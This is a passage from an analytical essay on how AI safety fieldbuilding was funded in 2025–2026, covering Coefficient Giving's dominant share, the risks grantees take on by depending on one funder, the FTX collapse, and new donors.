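| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No |
| BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | $7M | $33M | Yes |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. If the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million doesn't arrive, its 2026 share rises to 62%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimated in the spring that Coefficient Giving's share was probably well over half, which was about right either way.

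A new fieldbuilding organisation depends on Coefficient Giving even more than these shares suggest, because most other funders find their own grantees. Those that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, a sixth of the money from outside Coefficient Giving. Some of that comes from Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving. He is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor, is paying the rest.

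Coefficient Giving's team that funds fieldbuilding committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, according to Claire Zabel's 2022 account. In 2025 it committed over $150 million. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which looks for people to found AI safety organisations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

Coefficient Giving says it will keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. *Talent Constraints* adds that constraints on Coefficient Giving's public position keep it from funding several broad groups of projects, but doesn't list them. Some of the projects it leaves out seem to be good. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Jack Lewars, 2026) quotes Coefficient Giving as saying that it can typically recommend opportunities to other donors that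 are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

So a rejection by Coefficient Giving doesn't mean that a project is bad. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by one of its grantmakers, a commenter called Scott named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including MATS and Tarbell. He asked why money was sitting unspent for lack of grantmakers if such obvious uses existed. The grantmaker gave several reasons why an organisation it likes might still be short of money:

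- The organisation wants more varied funders, and money from anyone else is scarcer.
- It could put more money to good use, but below Coefficient Giving's current standard.
- It received a grant recently, and nobody has time to reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal.

Each of these calls for a different response from another donor. The first organisation needs funding from someone else even though Coefficient Giving would willingly fund it. The last two may only need a loan or a small grant to cover the wait. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant. This would be easy to do with the applicant's permission, and SFF's evaluators would no longer have to guess.

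### What grantees gain and risk

Coefficient Giving can give large sums quickly to grantees it believes in. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Its grantmakers also encourage people to ask for more. Redwood Research recently received a recommendation for more than $70 million over two years.

Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking partly by requiring fewer people to agree. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An organisation with no other large funder could therefore lose most of its budget if two people changed their minds. Resolution, whose only funder is Coefficient Giving, has accepted that risk for now. Of its $160 million in funding, $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. It hopes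 to raise money from other funders once it has results to show.

FAR.AI says the more than $30 million committed to it during 2025 came from a diverse group and supports its independence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. FAR.AI's independence depends more on how much each supporter gave than on how many there are. If one gave $25 million and the other four gave $5 million between them, losing the first would still force FAR.AI to make severe cuts.

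Dependence can also change what an organisation is willing to try. Lewars says he has been in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, acknowledges this danger in his letter, warning against thinking that a funder has all the answers and can slot grantees into its plan "almost like subcontractors". He also mentions in the letter that his wife works at MATS. Such connections are hard to avoid in a small field, and they would matter less if a second funder of similar size could also assess MATS.

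### One large funder or several

The invented case is a good argument for having one large funder. A funder that supports both organisations can see that the total would rise from 14 to 16, and can compensate the one that switches. If each organisation has its own funder, each funder sees only that its own grantee's result would fall from 7 to 6. Coefficient Giving also knows more about past grantees than anyone else, including things they have told it in private. It can prepare for different futures within one organisation. For example, one of its teams, led by Zabel, plans for transformative AI within a few years.

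A second large funder would need staff, and experienced grantmakers are so scarce that it might hire them from the first. Two funders can also each give a large sum to the same organisation without knowing about the other's grant. Lewars accepts these drawbacks but still prefers two Coefficient Givings to one twice the size. He discloses that he runs an advisory service for donors and a small fund, so he could benefit if donors spread their money more widely.

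Lewars's most persuasive argument is that a single funder may repeat the same mistake with every organisation it supports. If the organisation that switches produces 3 units instead of 6, the funder will have paid to make the field worse. With several funders, at least one would probably have kept paying for the second course, and the others could have seen which worked better. He also thinks that one organisation will rarely be good at judging both $100 million grants and $100,000 ones, because they need different amounts of checking and different attitudes to risk. Coefficient Giving seems to have reached a similar view when it handed its career grants to BlueDot.

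The most serious objection is the "unilateralist's curse". When any funder can act alone, a harmful project gets funded if just one of them misjudges it. In the table, each funder is assumed to independently have a 10% chance of backing a particular harmful project and a 30% chance of backing a good but unusual one.

| Number of funders | Chance that someone backs the harmful project | Chance that someone backs the good one |
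|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 15 | 79% | 99.5% |

Adding funders makes both good and harmful projects more likely to be funded, so whether several funders are better than one depends on how much damage a harmful project could do. Five funders are clearly better than one if the harmful project is a dull course that wastes $50,000, but may well be worse if it is a public campaign that could turn a political party against AI safety for a decade. Most fieldbuilding grants are closer to the course, so the case for several funders is stronger in fieldbuilding than in political advocacy.

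Lewars answers that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, and that they could share information. He also points out that a single funder can make a harmful choice with nobody to dissuade it. One commenter on the grantmaker's post thought Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight.

In 2026, SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose possible harms were in dispute. The panel can't veto anything. SFF created it after a round in which applicants faced delays and some projects that its evaluators had recommended did not go ahead. The panel is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it may also let a few well-connected organisations influence whether others get money.

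Funders who talk a lot may also start to think alike. The head of the Transformative AI Fund and one of its advisers also evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on its safety research. An applicant who approaches all of these funders may be asking some of the same people twice. It would help if funders shared facts about a project, such as its budget and existing grants, before deciding, and shared their opinions only afterwards.

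### What the collapse of FTX showed

For part of 2022, the field had a second large and ambitious donor, the FTX Foundation's Future Fund. Zabel wrote that year that the money available had risen substantially and that the Future Fund was taking applications alongside her own team's programmes. She planned to double her team's giving several more times. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the Future Fund ended with it.

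Supporters of a single funder can argue that the second, FTX, made things worse. It encouraged people to make plans, disappeared within days and damaged the reputation of organisations that had nothing to do with the fraud. Even an organisation that had refused FTX's money would still have suffered from being part of the same movement. The damage also spread through shared institutions. 80,000 Hours, for example, lost its chief executive because of its parent charity's crisis.

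Lewars draws the opposite lesson from FTX. He says it provided a fairly small part of the total funding, but its collapse was still incredibly damaging, so losing the dominant funder would be far worse. In 2022, grantees who lost FTX's money could at least turn to Coefficient Giving. If Good Ventures had failed instead, they would have had nowhere comparable to go.

His argument is the stronger one, though the collapse supports a narrower conclusion than "more funders are better". Having several independent funders makes small crises more common but fatal ones much rarer. If every funder has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, an organisation with one funder has a 5% chance of losing everything. An organisation with four equal and independent funders has about a 19% chance of losing at least a quarter of its budget, but only a 0.05% chance of losing more than half.

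The calculation assumes that the four donors are independent. If they all hold their wealth in shares of the same company, they could fail together, and the chance of losing everything rises back towards 5%. Having more donors also means more people whose conduct can embarrass the field. The collapse is therefore a reason to have a handful of funders with different sources of wealth, enough cash in reserve to survive losing one, and no single donor so prominent that everyone else's reputation depends on theirs.

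A grantee that replaces half of its money with promises from three small funds could end up less secure, because small funds may close or not give what they announced. The Long-Term Future Fund shrank and closed without any scandal. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened and that the figure is no longer on the fund's website. Coefficient Giving has been more dependable than either.

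### How much new money had arrived by late 2026

Many people expect wealth from AI to create the missing funders. Lewars writes of a potential windfall of more than $37 billion, which people hope will come largely from Anthropic shareholders. Coefficient Giving is also preparing for a wave of new donations, but said in September 2026 that it was unclear how much money would come or when.

Very little of this money had visibly reached fieldbuilding by 1 November. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. They were giving much more than before, but public attention to AI hadn't yet brought in much money from new funders.

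The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November it hadn't published a list of recipients or a way to apply. Its stated priorities are biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. A fieldbuilding programme might fit under one of these, for example by training biosecurity specialists, but budgeting for a grant would be unwise.

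Other new money is smaller or meant for research:

- Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years in September. His GTR AI Safety Fund supports individuals and new organisations anywhere, and its earlier grantees include Safe AI Germany. This is probably the most useful new source for fieldbuilders.
- Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, offered $5 million for safety research in the United States and Britain.
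- Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.
- Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round but hadn't published the results. Most of the donors it names, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, were already funding the field.

Some shareholders' money may be arriving less visibly, through advisers to wealthy donors. One such adviser, Longview Philanthropy, had aimed to move $200 million in 2026, up from about $60 million, and some of its clients could well work at AI companies. Still, most of the funding growth that fieldbuilders could see in 2026 came from funders they already knew.

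If Anthropic's shareholders start giving on a large scale, they won't make their funding decisions independently of one another. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that people who share a workplace, friends, advisers and a financial interest in one company's success will make similar enough choices to influence what gets funded. The post concedes that Anthropic's employees hold varied views, and that some might pay for campaigns to pause AI. But a fall in Anthropic's share price would hurt all of them, and few would be comfortable funding a group that wants to shut down their employer.

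Funders have begun to guard against this kind of conflict of interest. Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so it won't profit from the policies it pays people to promote. A fieldbuilding organisation that advises people on whether to work at Anthropic should consider the same problem before accepting a large gift from an Anthropic employee.

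Coefficient Giving wants organisations to expand now, because hiring takes time and a larger field could make better use of the new money when it comes. This is reasonable if the money comes, but if it doesn't, an organisation that has tripled its staff on one funder's advice will depend on that funder more than ever. Before accepting a grant to expand, its director should ask whether the grant lasts long enough to cover a slow year of fundraising, and what Coefficient Giving would do if no other funders contributed.
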